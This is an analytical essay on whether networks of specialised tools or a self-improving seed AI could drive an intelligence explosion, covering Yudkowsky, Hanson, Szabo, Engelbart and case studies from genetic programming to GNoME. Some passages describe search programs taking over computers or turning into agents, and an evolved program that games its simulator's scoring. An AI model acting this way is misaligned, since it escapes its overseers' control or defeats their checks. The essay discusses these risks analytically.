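He uses k, a letter borrowed from nuclear physics, for the ratio of each gain to the one before. Here k is 0.2. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. When k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In the first self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down.

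The comparison with uranium should worry both sides. Tools that improve one another a little may be far from an explosion, because the gains die out whenever k is below 1. But if k were just under 1, a modest improvement could raise it above 1 and set off an explosion, and the earlier fading gains would have given little warning.

The compiler also works alone, so it is a poor model of a network, where another program might discover new rules for it. In that case, the relevant k is that of the whole loop. Yudkowsky considered such loops, including one in which theorem-proving software helps engineers design computer chips. He didn't think that using computers to make computers gave a strong enough advantage to keep k above 1. He made this judgement in 2008 and gave no measurements to support it.

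### Why he called better tools "insufficiently recursive"

Yudkowsky expected k to be low because people did most of the difficult work in the loop and the tools left their minds unchanged. He used the phrase "insufficiently recursive" about Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that computers would help people invent better computer tools. In Yudkowsky's example, someone expects a word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive but has overestimated tenfold how much of their work is struggling with a typewriter, so the real gain is 2 per cent. Most of the work is thinking of good arguments and sentences, and the word processor can't improve the brain processes that do this.

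He pictures a chain of causes. Natural selection shaped the human brain, and people use their brains to develop methods such as science. These methods produce knowledge, such as how much weight steel can bear, which helps people build bridges. An improvement early in the chain affects everything after it. A better tool for drawing bridges comes near the end, whereas a seed AI could improve its own equivalent of the brain.

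A bond shows why it matters where the gains go. At 10 per cent interest, $100 earns $10 a year. If the owner keeps each payment in a drawer, she has $400 after thirty years. If she uses each payment to buy more bonds, she has about $1,745. With y for the total return, t for time and m for a constant rate, the two cases are

y = m · t  (gains set aside)

dy/dt = m · y  (gains reinvested)

In the second equation, the return grows faster the larger it already is, which gives exponential growth. Yudkowsky argues that human knowledge already grows like this, with k above 1, since discoveries help people make more discoveries. But the brain making the discoveries has stayed roughly the same for thousands of years. An AI that could also use its gains to improve its own equivalent of the brain would add a feedback loop that human history has lacked. He expects such a system either to quickly stop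 improving or to take off, because steady growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He doesn't think anyone can predict what a real AI would do by solving equations like these.

If k is already above 1 for people working with tools, then progress can accelerate without a change in the mind. Better tools could speed up that process, perhaps until nobody could follow all the results, which would be a singularity in the broad sense. Yudkowsky's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that the tools could continue the process without people.

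Hanson asked why only changes to the architecture of a mind should count as recursive. He argued that whenever people learn to control something new, they gain more ways to improve everything else. He also doubted Yudkowsky's guess that computers made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive. Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong test, because only gains that go into making better tools can compound. The criterion is fair, but the figure of 2 per cent for writing is an illustration, and it describes a tool that does the typing. The figure would be very different for a tool that did half of the thinking in chip design.

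### Insight, and whether many programs can replace one mind

Yudkowsky also argues from how a search finds things. He uses "insight" for a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He contrasts this with a parable about animals that evolve arithmetic one case at a time. They first evolve the ability to add five to a number, which helps them survive, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually they can handle nearly all the sums they meet, and no animal would gain anything by discovering addition in general.

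A collection of narrow programs could end up in the same position. Each covers the cases its makers needed, and none is designed to detect that twenty of those cases are really one problem. For now, people can notice this themselves. A program could also make such a discovery by luck, and Yudkowsky admits that evolution did so with the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. The ribosome can make far more kinds of protein than it made when it evolved.

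He also doubts that adding more programs could make up for the lack of a general mind. His 2002 paper observes that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. If a thousand scientists had together read every paper in a field, they would still have to share what they knew in words, which is slow. A single mind that had read all the papers could connect their contents directly.

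The chimpanzee comparison is a good reason not to judge a network by its number of programs, but it is less convincing when applied to engineering software. Six chimpanzees all lack the same abilities, whereas a circuit simulator and a layout program were made to do different jobs and can exchange millions of measurements a second. Most modern science has also come from groups that divided up the work, but every member had general intelligence, so their success doesn't show how well a network would do without it.

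### Natural selection as a precedent

Both sides can appeal to natural selection, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. It works much like a genetic algorithm, and it began when the first replicator, a molecule or group of molecules that made copies of itself, made copying errors that sometimes produced better replicators. Yudkowsky contrasts this with stars, since a star that burns longer doesn't make the next star more likely to do so. He calls evolution "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero". Evolution got from single molecules to people without understanding anything, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get a lot from blind search.

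But this search was slow. Hanson dates the first cells in the fossil record to 3.8 billion years ago. Evolution also can't plan two changes that help together but do harm separately. The genetic code, for example, uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several words have the same meaning. Giving one of the spare words to a new amino acid would allow new kinds of protein, but it would also garble every existing gene that used the word, unless a huge number of other changes happened at the same time. A programmer could make all of those changes with a search-and-replace command.

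For most of its history, natural selection improved organisms without improving its own search method. A better amoeba doesn't make mutation and selection work better. Yudkowsky names a few exceptions, including cells, DNA and sex. Sex changed the search by letting offspring combine useful genes from two parents, much as crossover does in a genetic algorithm. He thinks a good programmer would come up with these ideas in ten minutes, yet they mark the great stages in the history of life.

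Human intelligence then emerged without any comparable change in how evolution searched. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and it developed over a few million years of ordinary selection. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that better minds need not become exponentially harder to find. Progress sped up greatly afterwards, when people began to build on one another's ideas. On this reading, evolution's blind search led to rapid progress by first producing a general mind.

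Hanson tested against history the related claim that the largest accelerations come from changes to the mind or to the way of searching. If that were true, he argued, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but by his estimate the three increases were of similar size. Yudkowsky replied that farming mattered because it led to writing and to people who could spend their lives on one subject. Hanson's figures suggest that progress can speed up enormously without any change in the brain. But the farmers and factory owners already had general intelligence, so the figures can't show that machines could speed up progress without it.

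People could also try to repeat what evolution did, but deliberately and much faster. They would search among learning systems, scoring each one on how well it learns tasks it has never encountered. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an investor's description of the company Recursive, presents a similar plan. The company wants its system to find its own limitations, write its own tests and rewrite its own code, an approach modeled on biological and cultural evolution. The page is promotional and describes an aim more than a result.

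If such a search succeeded, it would produce a system that could learn almost anything, and an intelligence explosion would begin when that system took over the work of improving itself. Like Hutter's genetic algorithms, the search would lead to a singularity through general intelligence.

### Would the tools remain tools?

Even if specialised tools could start the process, companies might soon turn them into agents. A company whose design program waits for an engineer to approve each experiment will fall behind a rival whose program orders the experiments itself. A program that chooses its own experiments also gets better at its job, because it can collect the data it most lacks.

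A very powerful search might produce an agent without anyone intending it. A program that searches for the best way to meet a target can return solutions its users would never have considered. If it searches through plans of action, the best-scoring plan might begin by taking over more computers or building an agent to carry out the later steps, even if the program has no desire for power.

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention we would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge answered that such a machine would not be humanity's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

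However, Vinge was writing about a machine more intelligent than people, and an agent can be much more limited. A program that chooses its own chip experiments acts towards a goal, but it may have no knowledge of any other subject. Competition could therefore lead companies to take the engineer out of the process without making the program general. The danger from powerful search also depends on what the program searches through. If every candidate is an arrangement of transistors, none of them is a plan to take over a computer network. Such plans become possible when the candidates include actions in the wider world and the evaluator can predict their effects, but a tool that can do this is no longer very narrow. It's hard to say how often a real tool's best plan would be to turn itself into an agent, although such cases are easy to imagine.

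### The tool network and the seed AI compared

The table compares Drexler's network with Yudkowsky's seed AI. The last row is an inference from how each is supposed to work.

| | Network of specialised tools | Seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The shared stock of programs, methods and hardware | The AI's own code and design, including the parts that make improvements |
| Who chooses the next step | People at first, then increasingly services that direct research | The programmers at first, then the AI |
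| Role of people | Supply new ideas, set goals and judge results | Build the AI and improve it until it can continue without them |
| Likely speed | A growing speed-up across many organisations, slower wherever the work waits for people | Slow while programmers do most of the work, then possibly very fast |
| What sets the limit | The steps that still need people, and whether gains in one tool carry over to the others | Whether each gain leads to another at least as large, and eventually the hardware |
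| What an observer would notice first | Shorter development times in many fields | One AI project pulling ahead of all the others |

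## The view that specialised machines will dominate but growth will not run away

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for early work on digital money, agrees with Drexler that specialised programs will do most of the work, but he expects their growth to level off. In his essay *The Singularity* (January 2011), he points out that computers have helped people make better computers since the first compilers and circuit-design programs. He thinks this may even speed up economic growth without making it run away.

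Szabo argues mainly against the intelligence explosion, though his arguments about growth also apply to a singularity in the broad sense. He dismisses the idea of a singularity as a point beyond which nobody can predict, since by that standard the stock market and the weather are permanent singularities. A commenter replied that people can predict a good deal about both. Share prices tend to rise over decades, and disputes about the future climate concern only a few degrees.

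### Why Szabo expects specialists to win

Modern economies depend on an extreme division of labour, and Szabo thinks machines follow the same pattern. Engineers have automated human intelligence one small piece at a time, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and linear algebra, and later typesetting. At the start of the twentieth century, people saw mental arithmetic as a main sign of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of sums for each one a person does, and few people mind. Szabo argues that a general machine, if one ever appeared, would lose in the market because a specialised program would do each job far better.

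In the comments, Szabo added a mathematical argument about AIXI, Hutter's model of an agent that could learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI is impossible to compute. Szabo says that even a time-limited version needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the environment, whereas a program that starts with the right knowledge can be exponentially faster. For example, someone who knows nothing about a lock with 40 two-way switches may have to try all 2⁴⁰ settings, about 1.1 trillion, but someone who knows that each switch clicks in the right position needs at most 40 tries.

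A commenter objected that a general machine only has to earn more than it costs to run, as people do. It doesn't have to beat every specialist, and it could use the same specialised tools that people use. Szabo answered that people aren't truly general either, but are collections of special-purpose learning methods, some inherited and others picked up from parents, school and work. A machine could be such a collection too, however. His argument works against a learner that starts with no knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a machine with about as wide a range of abilities as a person.

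In Szabo's long-term forecast, quadrillions of kinds of specialised software do nearly all the intellectual work, while people entertain one another and live on income from the machines they own. He says this is not a singularity, because the change is gradual and most people never suddenly become obsolete. Another commenter thought the forecast was fairly close to what some believers in the singularity expect. Under the broad definition, Szabo and those believers differ mainly over how fast the change happens.

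### Growth curves that flatten

Szabo says that each automated operation has its own period of exponential growth, which eventually slows to form an S-curve. He bases this partly on physics. The amount of computing anyone can do depends on how many particles they can reach, and even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Exponential growth would eventually exceed this limit. He adds that practical limits arrive much sooner. Processor speeds had already stopped doubling when he wrote, and transport had improved very slowly since the 1970s.

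So the curve must flatten, but this alone tells us almost nothing about the next fifty years. Suppose some capacity stands at 1 today, doubles every two years at first, and has a ceiling K. A standard S-curve gives its size after t years as

x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t/2))

The table compares growth without a ceiling to growth under a low and a high one.

| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of one trillion |
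|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 33.6 million | 1,000 | 33.6 million |

With the high ceiling, people fifty years from now could not tell the S-curve from endless doubling. They would have lived through a 33-million-fold increase, which may well be more than anyone could follow. A commenter pointed to the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimates of the ultimate limits of computing, which are so high that they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and still leave room for many more doublings.

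The practical limits are therefore more important, and engineers have sometimes got round them by changing technology. Tim May, who worked at Intel in the 1970s and 1980s, gave an example in the comments, although he shared Szabo's doubts. By about 1980, the standard type of chip wasted too much power for its speed to keep doubling, so manufacturers moved to a more efficient type. When that type also reached its limit, they held speeds at about 3 to 3.5 gigahertz and put several processors on each chip. Damien Broderick describes the general pattern in *Excerpts from The Spike*. When one technology's growth slows, another takes over, so total growth can stay exponential even though each technology levels off.

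May himself worried about the cost of chip factories. A leading factory cost less than $20 million around 1970 and more than $5 billion when he wrote, about eight doublings in forty years. Manufacturers can build the next factory only if customers buy enough chips from the last one. This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the laws of physics, but we can't use either to predict when it would happen.

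### What evolutionary search can learn

Szabo, who had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, gives a more specific reason to doubt that they could run away. A genetic algorithm can learn only as much about the world as its simulator contains. If engineers evolve a bridge in a simulator that leaves out wind, the algorithm will not learn about wind, however many generations it runs. Szabo accepts that a computer can rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion from orbital data in seconds, but he thinks most of the world is much harder to simulate. He mentions that John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, had about twenty useful inventions, largely in electronics, after about twenty years.

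Szabo therefore predicts large improvements where simulations are good and small ones elsewhere, and expects the boundary to move slowly as simulations get better. If data mining or another search method in a network of tools could improve the simulators, evolutionary search would have more to learn from, and the boundary might move faster. Scoring designs by physical experiment avoids the errors that arise when a simulation leaves out something such as wind, but each result takes time to arrive, which slows the search.

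He is harsher about genetic programming that evolves its own genetic-programming code. To score a new search method, the program has to run searches with it. If one search takes an hour and the program tests 100 methods in each of 50 generations, the full run takes 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Evolving that program in the same way would take 5,000 of those seven-month runs, or nearly 3,000 years. Szabo concludes that the approach is useless, but the arithmetic shows only that it takes a lot of computing time. Many computers could share the runs, short trials might be enough to predict the results of long ones, and a better search method could save more time over thousands of later searches than it took to find.

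The last obstacle is communication. Szabo says that stored human knowledge, such as an encyclopedia, is nearly meaningless to a computer, and that people struggle to understand what most software produces. So programmers spend most of their time on user interfaces and on converting data between forms. In a network of tools, an engineer might have to translate each program's results for the next, which Drexler calls participation.

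Later work can test several of these claims. The market can show whether buyers prefer specialised programs to general ones. The record of inventions since 2011 can show whether evolutionary search has stayed within areas that are easy to simulate, and experiments can show whether programs benefit from evolving their own search methods. How well machines use written knowledge is also easy to check. Szabo's remark that the singularity is "basically a religious idea" is harder to test.

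### Hanson's aiding cycles

Hanson also expects most bursts of growth to fade, but his reasons come from economic history. In the posts that open the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. An aiding cycle is a chain of such tools that leads back to its start. Chip design offers an example with four tools, in which each arrow means "aids":

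chips → circuit simulators → layout programs → chip-making machines → chips

Programmers need fast chips to develop better simulators. They use the simulators to check whether a new layout program produces better circuits. The layout program then helps design better electronics for chip-making machines, which allows the machines to make better chips.

Hanson says that tools improve one another fastest when the loop between them is short and each tool helps the next a lot. He gives no figures, but suppose each tool passes on half of its gain to the next. A 16 per cent improvement in chips then improves simulators by 8 per cent, layout programs by 4 per cent and chip-making machines by 2 per cent, and the loop adds only 1 per cent more to the chips. In Yudkowsky's terms, k for the whole loop is 1/16. A loop of two tools with equally strong links would have a k of 1/4. Even if every tool passed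 on 90 per cent of its gain, the four-tool loop would return only about 66 per cent of the original gain.

Hanson calls a burst of mutual improvement a storm. He thinks storms usually run out quickly, and that "no more than three" in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He seems to mean the arrival of human minds, farming and industry, which he lists along with animal brains in an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson writes there that the first farmers were not much better at getting food than their immediate ancestors, but they improved faster. Each of these changes made innovations accumulate at least sixty times faster, within the time the economy had previously taken to double.

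To test people's intuitions, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that aid one another exceptionally well, and it plans to improve them in private until it can enter most industries at very low cost and "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding. One reader on Overcoming Bias wanted evidence that the company had a method for finding such sets of tools and hadn't just stumbled on one. Another thought secrecy would ruin the plan, because tool builders depend on the outside world for feedback as well as money.

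Hanson expects storms to fade because he counts only three that succeeded in the past. But he doesn't list the ones that failed, so we can't work out how often storms fail, and three successes are too few to say how likely a fourth is. He doesn't rule out a fourth. In a grant proposal published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he later offered to spend three years studying a future in which AI comes from a fairly steady accumulation of software.

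### Engelbart's laboratory

The closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute. In a 1962 report, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people much better at solving complex problems, with his own team as the first test group. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, the team put each new tool to use at once, so that every round of work would make them more effective in the next. Engelbart called this bootstrapping. In *A Lifetime Pursuit*, his daughter Christina Engelbart compares the expected gains to compound returns.

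On 9 December 1968, Engelbart showed more than a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with linked text and a video connection to colleagues at his laboratory. His chief engineer, Bill English, says in a note quoted in Landau and Clegg's *The Engelbart Hypothesis* that the team simulated some features, including networking. The programmers also kept their source code, designs and bug reports inside the system they were building, so they were using the system to help improve it.

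It didn't take over anything. Hanson says the laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The end may have come more slowly, since the institute sold the commercial rights to the system in 1977, and Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart* dates the loss of all the institute's funding to 1979 at the latest, after unfavourable peer review.

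In Overcoming Bias' *Friendly Teams*, Hanson argues that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that a team of a few dozen people can't supply them. He doesn't think Engelbart just lacked a few crucial ideas, and he doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped him much. Yudkowsky instead blamed the fact that the tools left their users' minds unchanged.

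*Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes how several of the most experienced engineers at Engelbart's laboratory left for the new Xerox research centre in Palo Alto in 1970 and 1971. In 1972 Engelbart divided the staff into compulsory discussion groups, which exposed widespread dissatisfaction with his leadership. The laboratory had also agreed to run an information service for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Relations with the agency that funded the network became tense, and one employee wrote that outsiders regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke".

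These troubles make the case a poor test of whether tools can keep improving one another. If the best engineers leave and the sponsor loses patience, the process stops whatever the value of k. But Hanson's view gets some support from the same employee, Richard Watson, who admitted in 1973 that his colleagues often saw network users' needs in terms of their own system, and so failed to meet them. A larger and more varied community of users might have corrected this kind of mistake.

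### From one laboratory to an economy

Even a perfect test of Engelbart's laboratory would show only what a small group can do. Hanson's explanation gives some reason to hope for more from a whole economy of tools, which has the large community that the laboratory lacked. Yudkowsky's arithmetic has the same implication. If a team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, he notes, a 50 per cent gain in its productivity speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. The world economy creates all the progress it uses, so it would get the full benefit of such a gain.

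An economy also contains many aiding cycles that share tools. In the chip example, one loop returns a sixteenth of each gain. If chips took part in seventeen such loops and the returns added up, the total return would be slightly larger than the original gain, and k would exceed 1. Real returns may overlap instead of adding up, but we can't tell which happens from the failure of a single loop.

Some of Hanson's readers thought Engelbart's idea had already succeeded elsewhere. One argued on Overcoming Bias that the whole computing industry is the UberTool, since nobody could arrange two billion transistors on a new chip without using current chips. Yudkowsky replied that humanity may be growing explosively compared with the rest of nature, but that the question was whether something could grow explosively compared with humanity. His reply concerns a local singularity, whereas the reader's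 example is relevant to a global one.

Another reader, on Overcoming Bias, explained why the industry's growth has still been slow enough to follow. Each generation of computers makes the next easier to build, but building it also takes factories, money and thousands of hours of skilled work, which computers can't supply on their own. The reader thought a self-improving AI would be different because it would need nothing but itself. Hanson asked why it should be so much more autonomous than a team of people improving their tools.

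The historical evidence so far supports Hanson over the readers who think the takeover has already happened. Each of the three great changes he identifies transformed growth within one doubling of the old economy. The world economy has doubled several times since the first computers, and its growth rate has risen nowhere near sixtyfold. But for most of that time, people did most of the design work in every loop.

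## How far can genetic algorithms and data mining invent on their own?

Genetic algorithms and data-mining programs have taken over some of that design work, and a few of their results count as inventions. To bring about a singularity in the broad sense, they would have to keep inventing across most of engineering, faster than people could follow. Their record goes back to the 1990s, so we can check how much of each invention came from the program and how much from people, who may have chosen the problem, supplied the evaluator or recognised that the result was useful.

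### Circuits

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted 76 cases in which genetic programming had matched the work of human inventors or scientists. A result got onto his list if it met any one of eight criteria:

1. It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
2. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new.
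3. It equals or beats an entry in an archive that an international panel of experts maintains.
4. It deserves publication as new science, whether or not a machine produced it.
5. It equals or beats the latest human solution to an old problem that people have solved better and better.
6. It equals or beats something that the field regarded as an achievement at the time.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
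8. It wins or holds its own in a regulated contest against people or human-written programs.

Some of the 76 results were counted generously. One is a simulated football program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. At least 22 are ordinary electrical circuits, such as filters and amplifiers.

One of the circuits was a filter that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. Each candidate was a set of instructions for building a circuit, and a circuit simulator scored the result. The best circuit in the first, random generation had a single working part, a capacitor that drained away some of the unwanted signal. It filtered poorly, but it gave the search something to improve. The final circuit was a ladder of seven capacitors and seven inductors, and it infringed a patent that George Campbell obtained in 1917.

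Koza's team took many of its problems from patents, so other people had already shown that a solution would be valuable. But the program didn't copy the patents. When the team set it to match six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, only one of its designs infringed the original. Koza explains that there are usually many ways to meet a specification, and nothing steers the search toward the one a person thought of.

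Matching those six circuits took runs of 80 hours on a cluster of 1,000 processors, or about 10¹⁷ processor cycles. A run of 28.8 days then produced two inventions that earned a new patent: better rules for tuning a common type of industrial controller, and new controllers that outperformed that type. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the same group had solved only toy problems, on a much less powerful machine. Koza puts the total increase in computing at about 130,000-fold, in five steps of roughly ten times each, and says that each step brought a more substantial kind of result. If that pattern held, a network of tools would need exponentially more computing just to keep its inventions improving at a steady rate.

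Simulators used most of the computer time. A tool that made them faster would therefore have sped up nearly all of this work, which is the kind of link that Hanson's aiding cycles depend on. Koza expected faster computers to produce inventions at an increasing rate. Some of the best-known later results have come from systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes the variations.

### An antenna for three satellites

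NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites, each about half a metre across. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved one. They first decided what kind of antenna to search for, which was a wire with four identical bent arms. Each candidate was a list of instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. A simulator calculated how the antenna would perform, and the program multiplied three penalties together to get a score, with lower scores being better:

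F = reflected power × error in signal strength × number of directions with too weak a signal

During tests of the first antenna, the mission changed to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to cover the region directly above it. An antenna with four identical arms has a blind spot there. The engineers switched to a single arm and rewrote the formula for scoring candidates. They also ruled out branching wires, which they had found hard to make accurately. The search couldn't have made either design change itself, because every candidate had four arms and the simulator didn't model manufacturing.

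Within a month the team had a new antenna, and a test in an echo-free chamber confirmed that it met the requirements. It went into orbit on 22 March 2006, the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a model of the satellite, two antennas of a contractor's conventional design had reached 38 per cent efficiency, while two evolved ones reached 93 per cent. The evolved design also took about three person-months, compared with five for the contractor's. A narrow program clearly beat a professional design here, but it designed only one component, and engineers chose the kind of antenna and defined what counted as "better".

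### A link between two sets of papers

Data mining can search existing writing for inventions. The standard example is a discovery by the information scientist Don Swanson in the 1980s. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Others reported that blood is unusually thick in people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose their circulation in the cold. Swanson connected the two and proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical study gave the idea some support.

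Swanson, however, made the link by hand. *A Graph-Based Recovery and Decomposition of Swanson's Hypothesis using Semantic Predications* (2013) describes software that rediscovered it semi-automatically, by following chains of statements extracted from medical papers. Rediscovering a link is easier than discovering it, because the researchers know which chain they hope to see. If a substance has 100 known effects, and each effect is connected to 100 diseases, there are up to 10,000 chains to consider. Part of Swanson's contribution was noticing that this chain deserved a trial.

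### Laws of motion from a pendulum

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) used genetic programming to find equations that fit measurements. Their program, which became known as Eureqa, started with random combinations of variables, numbers and operations such as addition and sine, then bred new equations from those that fitted best. The measurements came from simple laboratory equipment, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), which can move chaotically.

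They were looking for quantities that stay constant while the equipment moves, such as total energy. The trouble is that infinitely many useless expressions also stay constant. For any angle x, sin²x + cos²x equals 1, whatever the pendulum does. So the evaluator also required an equation to predict how one measurement changes with another. For example, the weight on a pendulum of length 1 moves along the circle x² + y² = 1. From this equation it follows that

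dy/dx = −x / y

At the point x = 0.6, y = 0.8, the rate is −0.75, so when x rises by 0.01, y should fall by about 0.0075. The program can check that against the recorded motion. It gives the useless expression no credit because no such prediction can be derived from it.

With 32 processor cores, the search took a few minutes for a weight on springs and 30 hours or more for the double pendulum, and it found the correct energy laws for both. The researchers could influence what kind of law it found by choosing which data to supply. It found the shape of the path from positions alone, and energy laws once they added speeds. Each search returned about ten equations, and the researchers chose one.

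Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. Hillar and Sommer proved that the published scoring formula gives every equation the same score when a system has more than two variables, and inferred that Schmidt and Lipson must have used a different one. They think the most likely candidate is a formula that has consequences of Newton's or Hamilton's laws of motion built into it. If they are right, the scoring formula contained some knowledge of physics from the start, much as Koza's circuit simulator contained knowledge of electronics.

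One result is more encouraging for the route through narrow AI. When the researchers started the double-pendulum search with pieces of the laws the algorithm had found for simpler equipment, the time fell from between 30 and 40 hours to 7 or 8. Earlier discoveries had made a later one about five times faster. But people selected the pieces, and physicists had known all these laws for centuries, so nobody had to work out whether they mattered.

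### A robot that ran its own experiments

Also in 2009, a team led by the computer scientist Ross King introduced Adam, a laboratory robot for studying yeast. Biologists knew of certain chemical reactions in yeast but not which genes produced the enzymes responsible. Adam proposed candidate genes, designed experiments to test them, ran the experiments and analysed the results. It compared how ordinary yeast and yeast without a candidate gene grew when given particular nutrients. The robot could start more than a thousand experiments a day, each lasting up to five days.

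Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, using a threshold that an incorrect hypothesis would pass one time in twenty. If all 20 had been wrong, about one would have passed by chance, but 18 did. The team searched the literature and found that other scientists already had strong evidence for six of the 20. Adam had treated these as open questions because its database was incomplete. For one enzyme, the researchers ran direct chemical tests by hand and confirmed all three genes Adam had proposed.

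The team called this knowledge modest, but thought the enzyme result might settle a 50-year-old puzzle. Adam also relied on human preparation. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its scientists helped to build the model of yeast chemistry that Adam reasoned from, and designed the basic format of the experiments. They also worked out why human scientists had missed the genes. Adam was a prototype, and the team's next robot, Eve, was meant to find drugs against diseases such as malaria.

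### Millions of predicted crystals

More recent tools produce far more candidates. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 listed as stable enough to be promising. Researchers usually estimate a crystal's stability with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how its electrons behave. DFT is slow, so GNoME learned from stored DFT results to make quick estimates. It then checked the best candidates with new DFT calculations and learned from those as well.

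This loop improved GNoME's estimates of what DFT would calculate, but it could not correct errors in DFT itself. According to a 2025 feature in Nature, DFT usually predicts crystals in which every atom has a fixed place, but in many real crystals similar elements swap places at random. The chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues trained a different program on crystals measured in laboratories. It predicted that 80 to 84 per cent of GNoME's promising crystals would be disordered in this way, so their properties might differ from those predicted.

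DeepMind points out that other researchers have independently made more than 700 of the compounds. This is good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right, although those researchers may not have needed the predictions. GNoME scored compounds for stability, but a stable compound may not be useful. For example, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found that more than 18,000 of the compounds contain extremely scarce radioactive elements.

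Making the crystals is slower than predicting them. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) describes a project that screened compounds for about $2.50 each in electricity. The team picked six to make and reported one new crystal. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) tested four programs that predict whether chemists could make a proposed material. Their predictions for 2,673 hypothetical materials were generally too optimistic. Chemists publish their successes much more often than their failures, so the programs have had few failures to learn from.

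A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, devises recipes, mixes and heats the ingredients, and identifies the products with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported 41 new compounds from 17 days of work. Critics replied that chemists had already made some of them and that A-Lab had misidentified others. An X-ray pattern that looks like a new crystal can come from a mixture of two known ones.

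The A-Lab team responded to these concerns in a formal correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the team upheld 36 of the 57 compounds attempted, left four as inconclusive, and claimed only that the materials were new to the system that made the predictions. Some critics still maintain that A-Lab discovered no new materials. A successor to A-Lab, described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), handles materials that react with air and uses a language model to help plan the experiments, so it no longer relies on specialised programs alone.

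### High scores that are mistakes

A search finds flaws in its evaluator as well as good designs, because both raise the score. In the 1990s, the software engineer Robert Feldt evolved programs to control a system that brakes aircraft as they land. Some programs scored almost perfectly by applying an enormous force. The force was too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded zero, and the landing appeared perfectly gentle. In reality, that force would have wrecked the aircraft. A person who examined the winning programs could see the problem, but another specialised program that took them as input might not.

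This matters even when the evaluator's faults are small. Suppose one candidate crystal in 10,000 is good, and the evaluator accepts every good one and one in 1,000 bad ones. Out of a million candidates, it accepts 100 good crystals and about 1,000 bad ones. It judged 99.9 per cent of the candidates correctly, yet about nine in ten of the crystals it accepted are bad. A larger search would yield more accepted crystals, but not a higher proportion of good ones.

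The chance patterns that data mining reports are a similar problem, and they multiply with the number of variables. Suppose a factory compares the number of cracked parts with 10,000 variables, none of which has anything to do with cracking. It uses the common 5 per cent level, at which an unrelated variable has a 5 per cent chance of appearing related. The expected number of false discoveries is

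10,000 × 0.05 = 500

Retesting the 500 patterns on new data would leave about 25, and a third test would leave about one. Without more data, the factory has to run experiments, and testing 500 patterns one after another at a week each takes nearly ten years. A much stricter threshold, such as 0.05 divided by 10,000, would eliminate nearly all the false discoveries, but many real but weak effects would fail it too.

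### No free lunch

No search method outperforms the others on every problem. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, as long as they never test the same candidate twice. This result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

A small example shows why. A carpenter has a thin, a medium and a thick plank, wants one that will hold a certain load, and has time to test two. Each plank either holds or breaks, so there are eight possible cases. The carpenter can use a cautious or a bold method. Both start with the thin plank and stop if it holds. If it breaks, the cautious method tries the medium plank and the bold method tries the thick one. The thin plank holds in four of the eight cases. In the other four, the medium plank holds in two and so does the thick one. Each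 method therefore succeeds in six of the eight cases.

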